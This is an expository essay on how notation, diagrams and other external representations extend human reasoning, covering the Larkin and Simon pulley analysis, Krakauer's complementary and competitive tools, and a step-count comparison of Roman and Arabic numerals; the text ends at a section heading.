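# Notation, visualization and external representations as extenders of human comprehension

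## What external representations are and how understanding is tested

External representations are marks, objects or displays outside the head that carry information people use in thinking. Written numbers, maps, graphs, abacus beads and computer screens all count. Cognitive scientists study them because they let people solve problems and follow arguments that they otherwise could not. How much they can help has become a practical question now that machines produce reasoning too long for anyone to follow unaided.

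Multiplication is a simple example, and Zhang and Patel (2006) use 965 × 273 in *Distributed cognition, representation, and affordance*. Someone doing it in their head might start with 965 × 3, which is 2,895. They have to remember that number while working out 965 × 70, which takes three more small products and two carries and gives 67,550. Then they have to remember both numbers while multiplying 965 by 200. According to the review *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*, people can hold only a few items in mind at once, about four by the current estimate and seven by an older one.

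On paper, the person still does the same nine small products and still has to know the multiplication table and what a "5" means, but the three partial results are now on the page. Writing a row one place further to the left multiplies it by ten without mental work. The columns line up the digits that belong together, so the final addition never involves more than three digits and a carry. The written working also lets someone else check the answer, 263,445.

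There is decent evidence that memory is the bottleneck here. *Memory Updating and Mental Arithmetic* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2016) counts at least five steps in multiplying two two-digit numbers mentally. Among 47 adults, those who were better at keeping a set of changing numbers up to date in memory were also more accurate at mental multiplication (a correlation of about 0.6), while plain memory for letters or locations did not significantly predict accuracy. This is only a correlation, and the number-updating task included some arithmetic. In a second experiment, the ability to update spatial positions, with no numbers involved, also predicted performance, but only on the harder problems.

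An experiment with objects comes closer to showing cause. *Interactivity mitigates the impact of working memory depletion on mental arithmetic performance* (Vallée-Tourangeau, Sirota and Vallée-Tourangeau, 2016) reports a study in which 52 students added eleven single digits, either with their hands flat on the table or while moving numbered wooden tokens. They got 56.0% of the sums right with their hands flat and 63.5% with tokens, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When they also had to repeat "the" aloud, which ties up the inner speech people use to rehearse a running total, accuracy fell to 26.9% with hands flat but only to 44.6% with tokens, although each sum took about ten seconds longer with tokens. So the tokens helped more when students had less working memory available. But students with their hands flat also couldn't point or count on their fingers, so the experiment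 can't separate the effect of the tokens from that of using one's hands.

### The basic terms

Zhang and Norman (1994), in *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks*, count both symbols and physical constraints as external representations. On an abacus, the beads stand for quantities and the frame limits how they can move, so the user has fewer rules to remember.

A notation is a system of written marks with rules for combining and reading them. In Arabic numerals, the 3 in 306 means three hundred because of its position, and the 0 keeps it in the hundreds place.

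A diagram carries information in the spatial arrangement of its parts. Giardino (2025), in *Cognitive Artifacts*, gives the example of drawing a circle for all humans inside a larger circle for all animals to show that all humans are animals. Diagrams, like notation, have rules for drawing and reading them, so the line between the two is blurry. Jill Larkin and Herbert Simon set out one reason to prefer a diagram in 1987. A drawing of an engine shows where the parts are, while a reader of a verbal description has to reconstruct their positions.

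An interactive visualization is a display that the viewer can rearrange while thinking. In *The Power of Representation*, a chapter of the 1993 book *Things That Make Us Smart*, Norman considers how to choose between three flights from San Diego to London. The printed timetable makes it easy to choose by arrival time but hard to choose by duration, because the reader has to subtract across midnight and a time difference. A chart with one line per flight, all starting at the same left edge, makes the longest flight obvious but makes it hard to read an exact departure time, such as 11:31. Norman hoped for screens that would switch between formats on demand, and a flight-booking site that re-sorts its results does this in a limited way.

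Distributed cognition is thinking that people and tools carry out together, studied as one system. An airliner cockpit is a standard example, because the crew and instruments together keep track of things that no single pilot holds in mind. Using the term does not require believing that a cockpit is aware of anything, a question Zhang and Patel explicitly leave to philosophers.

### Norman's account of things that make us smart

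Norman opens the chapter by claiming that "the power of the unaided mind is highly overrated". In his view, people got smarter mostly by inventing things to think with. The best argument for this view comes from a game. Two players take turns picking digits from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three digits that sum to 15 wins. Suppose player A has taken 8, 4 and 5, and player B has taken 2 and 3. What should B take next?

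Most people have to work through the sums. Writing the digits in a square, with 4, 3, 8 in the top row, 9, 5, 1 in the middle and 2, 7, 6 at the bottom, turns the game into tic-tac-toe, because every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15. Anyone who knows tic-tac-toe can then see that A is about to complete the diagonal from 4 through 5 to 6, so B must take the 6.

Psychologists call such a pair of problems isomorphs because they have the same formal structure but different objects or wording. The change in difficulty from one format to another is called the representational effect. Norman points out that the arithmetic version, which is harder for people, is easier for a computer program, because the spatial version requires the program to work out whether marks lie on a straight line. So whether a representation is good depends on who or what is using it and for which task.

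The same thing happens outside puzzles. The psychologist Ruth Day studied the prescription of an 81-year-old man who had had a mild stroke. His doctor had listed six drugs, each with its own schedule, and the man could not keep track of what to take or what he had taken. Day rearranged the list as a grid, with drugs down the side and times of day across the top. People who used the grid found it easier to say which pills to take at lunchtime and made fewer mistakes. The doctor's list worked for a doctor or pharmacist, who looks things up by drug.

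Norman also warns that people tend to stop thinking about whatever a representation leaves out. Things often get left out because nobody knows how to represent them, however important they are.

### Aids that leave a skill behind and aids that replace it

David Krakauer, a mathematical biologist who runs the Santa Fe Institute, divided cognitive artifacts (Norman's term for devices made to hold, show or process information) by what happens when users lose them. In the *Nautilus* essay *Will A.I. Harm Us?* (2016), he called an artifact complementary if people who practice with it keep a skill after it is removed, and competitive if, once it is removed, they are no better off than before they used it.

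The abacus is the favourite example of a complementary aid. Expert users stop needing the physical beads because they can move imagined ones. *Exbodiment* (2024) pairs the abacus with chess, which players learn on a board and can end up playing blindfolded. In *Complexity & Stupidity*, a 2016 interview with Sam Harris, Krakauer explained that Arabic numerals are also complementary, because a person who has learned them can multiply and divide in their head. The pocket calculator, by contrast, makes a person very good at long division only while they have it, and may leave them worse than before without it because they have forgotten the method.

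Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, turns this into a small mathematical model. Let C be competence, meaning how well the user performs with the tool gone, and let x be the share of steps that the user hands over to the tool. Let τ be the tool's transparency, the fraction of its workings that a user could rebuild mentally. Competence then changes over time as

dC/dt = r(1 − x)(τ − C) − μxC

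where r is the speed of learning and μ the speed of forgetting. Someone who hands over nothing (x = 0) climbs towards τ and stops there. Someone who hands over everything (x = 1) learns nothing and forgets steadily. A second equation makes x rise when the tool is available and competence has slipped below a threshold, and this creates a vicious circle: less skill leads to more reliance, which leads to less skill. With the model's baseline settings and a fully transparent tool, a well-trained user keeps the skill until the tool is available at about 0.87 of the maximum. Once the skill has collapsed, availability must fall below about 0.38 before it comes back.

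Those two numbers depend on the chosen settings, and Krakauer says no previous study has measured competence and reliance together in the way the model needs. The support for individual pieces varies. Satellite navigation is one of the better-supported cases. Over three years, people who used it more lost more spatial memory, and they had not started with a worse sense of direction. The evidence that abacus training improves memory generally is weaker than its fame suggests. A one-year classroom trial found no advantage over other teaching methods.

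John Danaher, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, raises a fair objection to the division itself, arguing that aids lie on a spectrum and that a pen and notepad fit neither category. Danaher thinks much better with them, never internalizes them, and does not feel replaced by them. Long multiplication supports this view. Arabic numerals let most adults do 12 × 4 in their heads, but most still need paper for 965 × 273, even after years of practice.

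A deeper complaint is that tools change the task as well as the person. Remembering with a to-do list means writing, keeping and checking the list, which are different skills from searching one's memory. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins therefore holds that a shopping list does not amplify memory at all. If he is right, people who lose an unaided skill do not necessarily lose understanding. A mathematician who always has paper loses little by depending on it. But dependence matters a great deal if the aid supplies answers and the person can no longer tell whether those answers are right.

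### Four tests of understanding

"Understanding" covers several abilities that can come apart, so it helps to ask what a person can actually do with a result. There are four tests:

- Check it: can the person tell whether the result is correct?
- Use it: can the person apply it to get something done?
- Predict from it: can the person say what will happen in a case they have not seen?
- Explain it: can the person say why it holds?

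A pupil can use an old trick to check that 965 × 273 = 263,445. The pupil adds up the digits of each number, and keeps adding until one digit is left. This gives 2 for 965 and 3 for 273, which multiply to 6. The digits of 263,445 also reduce to 6, so the answer passes. The trick catches most random slips, but a pupil can apply it perfectly with no idea why long multiplication works. That pupil passes the checking test, at least for ordinary slips, but fails the explaining test.

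Suppose the pupil forgets to shift the second row one place to the left and writes 6,755 instead of 67,550. The total is then 202,650, whose digits also reduce to 6, so the trick doesn't catch the error. A pupil who could explain the shift would know that the row stands for 965 × 70 and that 6,755 is far too small.

Adults at work show a similar split. Krakauer cites an analysis of roughly 400,000 coding sessions with AI tools. In one group of sessions, programmers delegated the work to the AI. This was fast and produced few errors, but it was associated with the least independent understanding. These programmers could use the code, and they would have scored well in a study that measured only speed and errors.

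Each of the four tests can also be run with or without the aid, and the results may differ. For example, a calculator user may pass the using test only with the calculator, while an abacus expert passes it even without the abacus.

### Fixed gains and growing gains

In the 1960s, Douglas Engelbart wanted computers to augment human intellect, and Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen have since taken up the idea for AI, as the Psychology of Technology Institute's *Cognitive Artifacts* (2019) recounts. Such tools might let human understanding keep pace with machine reasoning, or they might only delay people falling behind, depending largely on what kind of gain they bring.

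A constant-factor gain divides the effort by a fixed number, however large the problem grows. For example, grouping tally marks in fives makes them quicker to read, but writing a thousand still takes a thousand strokes. A growth-rate gain makes the effort rise more slowly as problems grow, so the advantage keeps increasing. Arabic numerals provide this kind of gain for writing numbers, since a thousand takes four digits and a million takes only seven.

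How long an aid stays useful depends on whether it cuts the work of reading by a fixed factor or slows how fast that work grows as arguments get longer. Suppose that machine-written arguments doubled in length every year. If an aid cut the work of reading them to a tenth, the work would return to its original level in a little over three years. An aid that slowed the growth could stay useful much longer, and might keep up indefinitely if it slowed the growth enough.

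An aid can also make the work grow more slowly with problem size on one test of understanding and give no help on another. If both numbers in a multiplication have twice as many digits, redoing it by hand takes about four times as many small products, while the pupil's digit trick takes only about twice as much adding. The trick saves a larger share of the work as the numbers get longer, but the pupil still cannot explain the shifted row.

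## Theory of why the format of information changes the work

Whether an aid brings a fixed or a growing gain depends on what the reader has to do at each step of a problem. *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (Larkin and Simon, 1987) analyzes this for sentences and diagrams by modeling the reader as a simple computer program. In the model, the facts of the problem are on paper, and the reader's knowledge is a set of if-then rules in memory. One rule is that if a rope runs over a frictionless pulley, it pulls equally hard on both sides.

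### Same information, different work

Two representations are informationally equivalent if a reader could infer everything in each from the other. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, the same inferences are equally quick and easy to draw from both. Ruth Day's pill grid and the doctor's list are only informationally equivalent, because finding the lunchtime pills means reading one column of the grid but all six entries of the list.

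Researchers need informational equivalence to compare a diagram with a text fairly. If the diagram contains facts that the text lacks, people may do better with it because they know more. Adding a diagram to a text causes a similar problem, because readers then meet the same facts twice. According to the Psychonomic Society's *A picture is worth a thousand words*, Ortegren, Serra and England argued that a diagram may sometimes help memory no more than repeating the text once.

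Computational equivalence is harder to pin down. Larkin and Simon admit that "easily" and "quickly" are not precise terms, and how easy an inference is depends on which rules the reader knows. They divide the reader's work into three parts:

- Search: finding the facts that a rule needs.
- Recognition: noticing that those facts fit the rule.
- Inference: drawing the conclusion and adding it to what is known.

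They expected format to affect mainly search and recognition. A reader who applies the same rules to either format draws the same conclusions. Better rules help with both formats. For example, a physicist who knows that a rope pulls equally hard along its whole length works faster than someone who derives this from Newton's laws each time.

### The pulley problem

Their simplest example is a frictionless system of two weights, three pulleys and some ropes. The first weight hangs from the left end of a rope that runs over pulley A, and the right end of that rope helps hold up the second weight. Pulley A hangs from the left end of another rope, which runs over pulley B, under pulley C and up to the ceiling. Pulley B hangs from the ceiling, and pulley C provides the rest of the support for the second weight. The problem is to find how many times heavier the second weight is than the first if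 nothing moves.

Most readers will want to draw this problem, as did everyone Larkin and Simon watched try it. The table counts the first weight as 1, which makes the answer 5. Reaching that answer takes seven inferences in either format.

| Step | Conclusion | Entries searched in the list | Possible false starts on the diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The left side of the first rope carries 1 | 25 | 0 |
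| 2 | The right side of that rope also carries 1 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | The rope holding pulley A carries 1 + 1 = 2 | 20 | 1 |
| 4 | The same rope carries 2 after pulley B | 19 | 0 |
| 5 | It still carries 2 after pulley C | 14 | 1 |
| 6 | Pulley C holds up 2 + 2 = 4 | 22 | 0 |
| 7 | The second weight is 4 + 1 = 5 | 31 | 0 |
| Total | | 138 | 3 |

Larkin and Simon broke the wording into a list of 25 short entries, each stating one fact, such as which rope a weight hangs from. Their imaginary reader looks at recent conclusions first, then continues from the entry that held the last useful fact. Step 1 takes 25 look-ups because the rule applies only if the weight hangs from no other rope, so the reader has to check the whole list. Step 7 also requires checking the whole list, which by then includes six earlier conclusions as well.

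On the diagram, the reader starts at the first weight and follows the ropes. The reader can see all the information at one place at once, and never has more than two neighbouring places to move to. The reader could still go wrong three times, but each wrong attempt fails immediately. At step 2, for instance, the reader might try to add up the pulls on pulley A before knowing how hard the right side of the rope pulls.

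The two columns count different things, so 138 and 7 can't be compared directly. A person looking at the diagram still has to take in the relevant facts, and going by the conditions written into the rules, the seven steps use 40 of them. If taking in a fact takes the same effort in both formats, the list requires about three and a half times as much work as the diagram, rather than twenty times as much.

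The model also predicts a growth-rate gain, meaning that the diagram's advantage will grow with the size of the problem. If the problem had twice as many ropes and pulleys, the list would have twice as many entries and the solution would have twice as many steps. Each step would require searching about twice as many entries, so the total would roughly quadruple, to about 550. On the diagram, each step would still involve only neighbouring places, so the work would only double.

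### Cheng's test

Peter Cheng, who studies representations at the University of Sussex, later tested the pulley problem on people. Participants solved three versions that varied in complexity, using a diagram, a table or a list of sentences. The formats gave the same information but differed in how closely they tied it to positions on the page. Problems were up to six times easier with the diagram than with the sentences. Cheng summarizes this as a six-fold benefit in *What Constitutes An Effective Representation?*.

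The other results fit the theory less well. A table groups facts by row and column, so it should have saved some searching, but overall it was no better than the sentences. The model also predicted that the diagram's proportional advantage would grow as the problem became more complex, but it did not. Three versions of one puzzle are too few to rule out a growing advantage on much larger problems, but they count against assuming one.

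A likely reason the model gets the size roughly right but the growth wrong is that people do not search a list line by line, as the imaginary reader does. Cheng's explanation is that the formats led people to use different strategies, and that some made it easier to see a route to the answer and plan ahead. Someone who can see from the drawing that the ropes lead from one weight to the other knows roughly what the solution will look like before calculating anything.

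### What the eye does for free

Larkin and Simon thought that recognition mattered more than search, and they used a geometry problem to show why. Two lines cross between two parallel lines, and one cuts the other's segment between the parallels in half. The task is to prove that the two resulting triangles are identical in shape and size.

The textbook rules for such a proof are about angles and sides, which the problem's wording doesn't mention, so a reader without a figure has to construct them. Larkin and Simon's computer program took 41 steps to add 78 entries for points, segments, angles and triangles, and then only five steps to do the geometric reasoning. About nine-tenths of the steps therefore added information that anyone can see in the figure.

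They assumed that the eye does this part of the work at "essentially zero cost". That is reasonable for spotting a triangle but less safe for other visual judgements, since people judge some visual quantities much better than others. The program spent most of its steps on this part of the work, so the size of the diagram's advantage here depends heavily on how much effort looking is assumed to take.

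Diagrams can help in the same way when the subject is not spatial. Economists draw price on the vertical axis and quantity on the horizontal one. The demand line slopes down, the supply line slopes up, and they cross at the market price. A tax of k dollars per item raises the supply line by k. The crossing point moves up along the demand line, and the reader can see at a glance that the price rises by less than the tax.

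The same result takes longer in algebra. If buyers will pay a − bQ for quantity Q and sellers want c + dQ, solving the equations with and without the tax gives a price rise of

kb / (b + d)

which is less than k whenever b and d are both positive. But the algebra gives the exact amount, and it covers every pair of straight lines with these slopes at once. The drawing shows one pair.

People also use visual layout when reading algebra, even when the layout has no mathematical meaning. In *How Abstract Is Symbolic Thought?*, Landy and Goldstone (2007) asked people to judge whether equations were valid and varied the visual grouping of the symbols, for example by changing the spacing. In all four experiments, people were most accurate when the grouping matched the order of operations, such as when symbols to be multiplied were close together. This makes the contrast between sentences and diagrams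 less sharp than one would expect from Larkin and Simon's model.

### Offloading, re-representation and constraint

Scaife and Rogers (1996), in *External cognition*, approved of Larkin and Simon's step-by-step approach but thought it focused too much on what happens in the head. They proposed three ideas for building an account of how people go back and forth between their own thoughts and the page.

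Computational offloading means that a display reduces the mental effort needed to solve the same problem. For example, a figure shows angles that someone reading a description would have to construct. Re-representation is their term for the representational effect, as when multiplication is easier in Arabic numerals than in Roman numerals.

Graphical constraining is the most interesting of their ideas. A drawing can limit which conclusions a person can reach. Anyone who draws a circle for humans inside a circle for animals, and the circle for animals inside a larger one for living things, has necessarily put humans inside living things too. Someone who instead writes that humans are animals and that animals are living things still has to infer that humans are living things, and could write a third sentence that contradicts the first two.

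These ideas overlap, and none of them predicts how large a benefit will be. Scaife and Rogers wrote in 1996 that little was known about the cognitive value of any kind of graphics. They pointed out that popular assumptions, such as that animations are better than still pictures and three dimensions better than two, don't explain what people gain from the newer format.

### More than saving effort

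In *Thinking with External Representations* (2010), the cognitive scientist David Kirsh says he thinks people make external representations only partly to save memory and effort. He gives the example of a sentence saying that, in a right-angled triangle, a line from the right angle to the midpoint of the longest side is half as long as that side. Most people reach for a pencil to understand this, though nobody needs one to understand that the soup is boiling over.

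Drawing the triangle makes the sentence clear but doesn't show why it is true. Adding an upside-down copy of the triangle, joined to the original along the longest side, makes a rectangle. The longest side is now one diagonal of the rectangle, and the line from the right angle is half of the other diagonal. The diagonals of a rectangle are equally long and cut each other in half, so the sentence must be true. A person who has drawn this can pass the explaining test, and the crucial step was drawing the rectangle, which the sentence never mentioned.

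The earlier conference paper *Interaction, External Representation and Sense Making* (2009) lists eight ways in which external representations increase what people can think. Some, such as making certain inferences easier, are familiar from Larkin and Simon, but others are not part of their model. A drawing gives several people the same object to think about and point to, and it remains in front of them while they discuss it. People can also keep adding to it until it is far more complicated than anything they could imagine at once.

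Kirsh concludes that external representations let people think things that were previously unthinkable. This is close to the weaker claim that they save effort, because saving enough effort can make a task possible. Someone who can hold four items in mind cannot do a task that requires holding nine, but can do it with an aid that cuts the requirement to three.

Kirsh also considers the work people do on the representation itself. Larkin and Simon assumed that the reader solves the problem in the format given, without translating it into another. They acknowledged that people often do translate, and that people need to know how to construct a good diagram, but their count of look-ups includes none of this work. Even with a finished map, most people first turn it to line up with the streets around them.

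### Cognitive dimensions, applied to equations for collisions

Thomas Green wanted designers to think about how much work it takes to make and change a representation. His cognitive dimensions of notations, which he later developed with Marian Petre and Alan Blackwell, are a set of terms for discussing what a notation makes easy or hard. One of them is viscosity, the amount of work a small change requires. Paper flowcharts have high viscosity, since inserting one step means moving boxes and redrawing arrows. The same change in a computer drawing program may take a few seconds.

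The physics of collisions is a good case to try them on. A 5 kg ball moving right at 2 metres per second hits a 3 kg ball moving left at the same speed, and no energy is lost. With m for mass, U for velocity before the collision and V for velocity after it, textbooks give two equations:

m₁U₁ + m₂U₂ = m₁V₁ + m₂V₂

½m₁U₁² + ½m₂U₂² = ½m₁V₁² + ½m₂V₂²

Solving them shows that the heavier ball bounces back at 1 metre per second and the lighter one at 3. Cheng uses several of Green's dimensions to judge notations like this one:

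- Closeness of mapping is how far the notation resembles what it describes. The equations do badly here. They don't show which ball is on the left, and one of their two solutions has the balls passing through each other unchanged.
- Visibility is how easily a reader can pick out what matters. A physicist recognizes ½mU² as energy of motion at a glance, while a beginner may see only a string of letters.
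- Hard mental operations are steps that overload the reader. Working out in one's head what would happen if one ball were heavier is an example.

Christiaan Huygens and Christopher Wren showed the Royal Society a diagram for the same problem in 1669. Cheng's redrawn version has three evenly spaced horizontal lines of equal length, all crossing one vertical line. The top line shows the speeds before the collision, here 2 units on each side of the vertical. The middle line shows the masses in proportion, with 1.5 units on the left for the lighter ball and 2.5 on the right for the heavier one. Straight lines drawn through the ends of the top and middle lines mark the ends of the bottom line. It extends 1 unit to the left and 3 to the right, which are the speeds after the collision.

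The diagram replaces a pair of simultaneous equations with ruler work, but it has drawbacks. If the problem gives one speed from before the collision and one from after it, the person has to try several drawings until the masses fit, while the equations need no trial and error. The equations also have lower viscosity, because anyone who has solved them in general can change a mass by putting in a different number. Green's terms help designers notice such trade-offs, but they don't give a score, so a designer still has to decide which operations people will do most often.

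### When a diagram gets in the way

Keith Stenning and Jon Oberlander argued in 1995 that diagrams are easy to reason with partly because they can express less than language. A drawing usually has to specify details that a sentence can leave open.

Suppose we know only that Ann, Ben and Carla are sitting in a row and that Ann is not at the left end. One sentence can say this, but a drawing has to put each person in a particular seat, and four different drawings fit the description. With ten people in the row, 3,265,920 drawings fit, while the sentence barely gets longer. In this case, the diagram's disadvantage grows with the size of the problem.

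One way around this is to draw Ann beside the row, with a crossed-out arrow pointing to the left-hand seat. But the reader then has to learn what a crossed-out arrow means, and the more such symbols a drawing has, the more it resembles a written notation. The reader also has to know which details are accidental. For example, a supply-and-demand drawing might show a tax raising the price by exactly half its amount, but the reader would be wrong to conclude that this always happens.

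Larkin and Simon put "sometimes" in their title because they did not think every diagram helps. A diagram can put related facts side by side, but the person drawing it may fail to do so. Physics students, for example, are supposed to draw each object separately, with all the forces acting on it. Beginners often put a force that acts on one object into the drawing of another, which separates facts they need together.

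The reader also has to know how to use the diagram. *Cognitive Science Approaches To Understanding Diagrammatic Representations* (Cheng, Lowe and Scaife, 1999) describes a study by Lowe in which people grouped the markings on a weather map of Australia. Two sets of curved lines lay far apart, in the south-west and south-east corners. Professional forecasters knew enough about weather to group them together despite the distance, while beginners in meteorology treated them as separate.

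Some diagrams even make students do worse. *Case of two electrostatics problems* (2020) reports that introductory physics students who received a diagram did significantly worse than other students on one problem about standing waves and two electricity problems that required thinking about initial and final conditions. It also cites research in which students who drew correct force diagrams scored higher, while those who drew incorrect ones did no better than students who drew nothing. That doesn't prove that drawing helps, because students who can draw a correct force diagram probably already understand the physics better.

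### Real work and practice

Counts of look-ups are hard to convert into time saved at work, because the saving depends on how much of a task is spent finding and recognizing facts. If that part takes up half of an engineer's time on a task, making it six times faster cuts the total by about 42%. If it takes up a tenth, the saving is about 8%, and drawing the diagram may take as much time as it saves. Researchers can't calculate these shares from the structure of a problem, so they have to watch people do the job.

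Theory also leaves open whether practice removes the difference between formats. In Larkin and Simon's account, training gives people new rules for whatever format they use. A chess expert, for example, sees an open file, a clear line of squares running up the board, where a beginner sees separate empty squares. Someone who worked with lists every day might similarly learn to pick out patterns in them, which would shrink the diagram's advantage. But experts also get better at reading diagrams, as the forecasters did with their map, so the gap could stay the same or widen. To find out, researchers would have to test the same people on both formats before and after long practice.

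## Numerals compared by counting steps

Number systems are well suited to step counting because every step of a sum can be listed. Tallies, Roman numerals and Arabic numerals are also informationally equivalent, as long as the Roman system has enough symbols.

### Writing 4,032

A tally has one mark for each thing counted, so 4,032 takes 4,032 marks. Writing a tally takes almost no learning, but the reader has to count the marks. According to *Origins of numbers*, people struggle to tell exactly how many marks there are at a glance when there are more than three or four, which is why so many cultures began to group them.

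Roman numerals are additive. Each symbol has a fixed value (I is 1, V is 5, X is 10, L is 50, C is 100, D is 500 and M is 1,000), and the reader adds the values. So 4,032 is MMMMXXXII, which takes nine symbols. Writing 4 as IV instead of IIII became customary only in the Middle Ages, and the comparisons below don't use it.

Arabic numerals use place value, the rule that makes the 3 in 306 mean three hundred:

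4,032 = 4 × 10³ + 0 × 10² + 3 × 10¹ + 2 × 10⁰

This takes four digits, and reading the number involves multiplying as well as adding, though practised adults, unlike children, no longer notice. Columns and carries are the main obstacles for children learning to calculate, according to De Cruz, Neth and Schlimm in *The cognitive basis of arithmetic*.

### How the length grows

A tally for the number N has N marks. An Arabic numeral has about log₁₀ N digits (rounded down, plus one), so making a number ten times larger adds a single digit. Roman numerals start out close to the Arabic ones and then fall behind:

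| Number | Tally marks | Roman symbols, with M the largest | Arabic digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 32 | 5 | 2 |
| 4,032 | 4,032 | 9 | 4 |
| 40,032 | 40,032 | 45 | 5 |
| 4,000,032 | 4,000,032 | 4,005 | 7 |

Roman numerals have only seven symbols, so they need another M for every additional thousand. For large numbers, they are about a thousand times shorter than tallies, but their length still grows in proportion to the number. In place-value notation, the length grows only with the logarithm of the number.

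Roman numerals can stay short if new symbols are added for larger numbers. With symbols for 5,000 and 10,000, the number 40,032 again needs only nine symbols. Adding two symbols for each extra decimal place would keep the average at 2.5 symbols per place, so the length of a numeral would grow with the logarithm of the number, as it does in Arabic notation. But larger numbers would always require learning more symbols, while Arabic notation uses the same ten digits for any number.

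This matters less in practice than in theory, since most people never write numbers above some limit. Some round numbers, such as 1000 (M), are shorter in Roman numerals.

Numerals can also be short without place value. The ancient Greeks used 27 letters, nine for the units 1 to 9, nine for the tens 10 to 90 and nine for the hundreds 100 to 900, so 208 took two letters and 400 took one. The Babylonians used place value in base 60, but they built each digit out of repeated marks, so 57 took twelve marks. Greek numerals were shorter, but their users had more symbols and more sums to memorize.

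### Multiplying 56 by 72

The usual written method with Arabic numerals takes four products of single digits:

- 2 × 6 = 12, so write 2 and carry 1.
- 2 × 5 = 10, plus the carried 1, makes 11. The first row is 112.
- 7 × 6 = 42, so write 2 one place to the left and carry 4.
- 7 × 5 = 35, plus the carried 4, makes 39. The second row is 3,920.

Adding the rows involves one more carry and gives 4,032.

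Schlimm and Neth (2008), in *Modeling ancient and modern arithmetic practices*, worked out a comparable pen-and-paper method for Roman numerals. It multiplies every symbol of one number by every symbol of the other. Since 56 is LVI and 72 is LXXII, there are 3 × 5 = 15 products:

| | L | X | X | I | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **L** | MMD | D | D | L | L |
| **V** | CCL | L | L | V | V |
| **I** | L | X | X | I | I |

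Collecting the symbols, largest first, gives MM DDD CC LLLLLL XX VV II. The person then simplifies this using a short table: five Is make a V, two Vs make an X, five Xs make an L, two Ls make a C, five Cs make a D and two Ds make an M. Here the two Vs become an X. The six Ls become three Cs, which combine with the other two Cs to make a D. The four Ds then become two Ms. The result is MMMMXXXII.

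The Roman method has more steps, but each is easy. The user writes every product straight onto the page, so they don't have to carry anything in their head. The position of a symbol doesn't matter either, since a D is worth 500 anywhere on the page.

### A million additions

Schlimm and Neth built computer models of arithmetic with Roman and Arabic numerals and ran them on 1,000,000 additions and 10,000 multiplications. They counted elementary steps such as reading a symbol, moving to the next one, recalling a fact, holding a result in mind and writing something down. The Roman inputs were about 2.6 times as long as the Arabic ones, and multiplying them required recalling about 6.8 times as many multiplication facts.

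The second figure follows almost entirely from the first. From 1 to 100, Roman numerals average 5.01 symbols and Arabic numerals 1.92 digits. Multiplying each symbol in one numeral by each symbol in the other therefore takes about 25 products with Roman numerals and 3.7 with Arabic numerals, a ratio of 6.8. For longer numbers the ratio would settle at about 6.25 (2.5 squared), provided there were enough Roman symbols. Arabic numerals therefore reduce the number of products only by a constant factor compared with an extended Roman system.

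Roman numerals demanded less memory than Arabic numerals. Multiplication requires learning 28 pairs of the seven Roman symbols, ignoring order, compared with 45 pairs of the digits 1 to 9. For addition, the six simplifications replace a table of sums. The Roman methods also required holding less in mind at any moment.

The fifteen products above are tedious, but anyone could do them. This is hard to square with the common view of Roman arithmetic. Discover's *How Medieval Europe Finally Ditched Roman Numerals*, for example, calls the numerals "hopeless" for more complex calculations and blames them for limiting trade and science. Schlimm and Neth go further in the numerals' defense and call the two systems computationally similar. That seems generous for multiplication, since a clerk would surely notice having to look up nearly seven times as many facts.

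The 6.8 also depends heavily on the method used. Someone multiplying LVI by LXXII could look up L × X once and write D twice, because X appears twice in LXXII. Treating the two Is the same way cuts the look-ups from fifteen to nine. Across the numbers from 1 to 100, Roman numerals would need less than twice as many look-ups as Arabic ones with this shortcut, although the person would still write as many symbols as before. The comparison may well be unfair to Roman numerals, since the Roman method was a modern invention and schoolbook Arabic multiplication has had centuries of refinement.

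### What the counts leave out

To convert a step count into a time, researchers would need to know how long people take to read a symbol, recall a fact or write an X, and these times vary even between steps that look alike. De Cruz and colleagues report that people add 16 + 4 faster than 16 + 3, although the second sum is smaller, probably because reaching a round number is easier or better practised. A model that counts each sum as one recalled fact does not account for the difference.

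Hardly anyone has trained people equally well in both systems and timed them, though that would be the obvious test. The historian Paul Tannery tried something similar on himself in the 19th century. He practised Greek numerals and found that calculations took "little longer" than with modern ones. This favours the Greek system, but it is one man's impression, and he gave no further details.

The models also assume that everything has already been learned. In *Learning Number Notations*, Weiers, Gilmore and Inglis (2025) studied learning directly, using made-up symbols so that nobody already knew them. They repeatedly showed 204 adults the first twelve numerals of an unfamiliar system in order, without explaining the rules. Half saw an additive system and half saw a place-value one, both in base 3. Participants then chose the larger of two numerals. On numerals they had not seen before, the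 additive group was right 85% of the time and the place-value group 76%.

So additive numerals may be somewhat easier to learn. But nobody in the study had to add or multiply, and each numeral had at most five symbols. The study doesn't show which system people would prefer after years of use, or for large numbers.

### The counting board

A more basic problem with treating the Roman method as history is that no evidence shows Romans doing sums this way. Stephen Chrisomalis, an anthropologist who studies number systems, told East in an interview that he knew of at least five modern attempts to show how Romans might have calculated with their numerals. But he said historians already know that the Romans used an abacus with pebbles.

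Medieval Europeans inherited the method. World History Commons' *History of Pre-Modern Math* describes a counting board with lines for 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and spaces between them for 5, 50 and 500. To show 4,032, the user puts four counters on the thousands line, three on the tens line and two on the ones line. Each counter matches one of the nine symbols in MMMMXXXII, so copying the answer down takes no thought. The empty hundreds line serves as a zero.

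To add on the board, the user combines the counters for both numbers, then replaces groups of counters with single counters of higher value. For 56 + 72, this puts two counters in the 50 space, two on the tens line, one in the 5 space and three on the ones line. The user replaces the two 50s with one counter on the hundreds line, and the board shows 128. Multiplication and division take more skill, according to Communications of the ACM, but people did both.

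The board had other advantages. People who couldn't read could use it, and merchants could change what the lines stood for. That helped with money, because columns based on ten didn't fit a system with 12 pence to the shilling and 20 shillings to the pound.

People used Roman numerals to record numbers and a counting board to calculate, so the fair comparison is between Roman numerals with a board and Arabic numerals with a pen, rather than between the two on paper. Schlimm and Neth's simulation didn't cover this comparison, although De Cruz and colleagues say an abacus would make the Roman methods considerably simpler.

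### Why people switched

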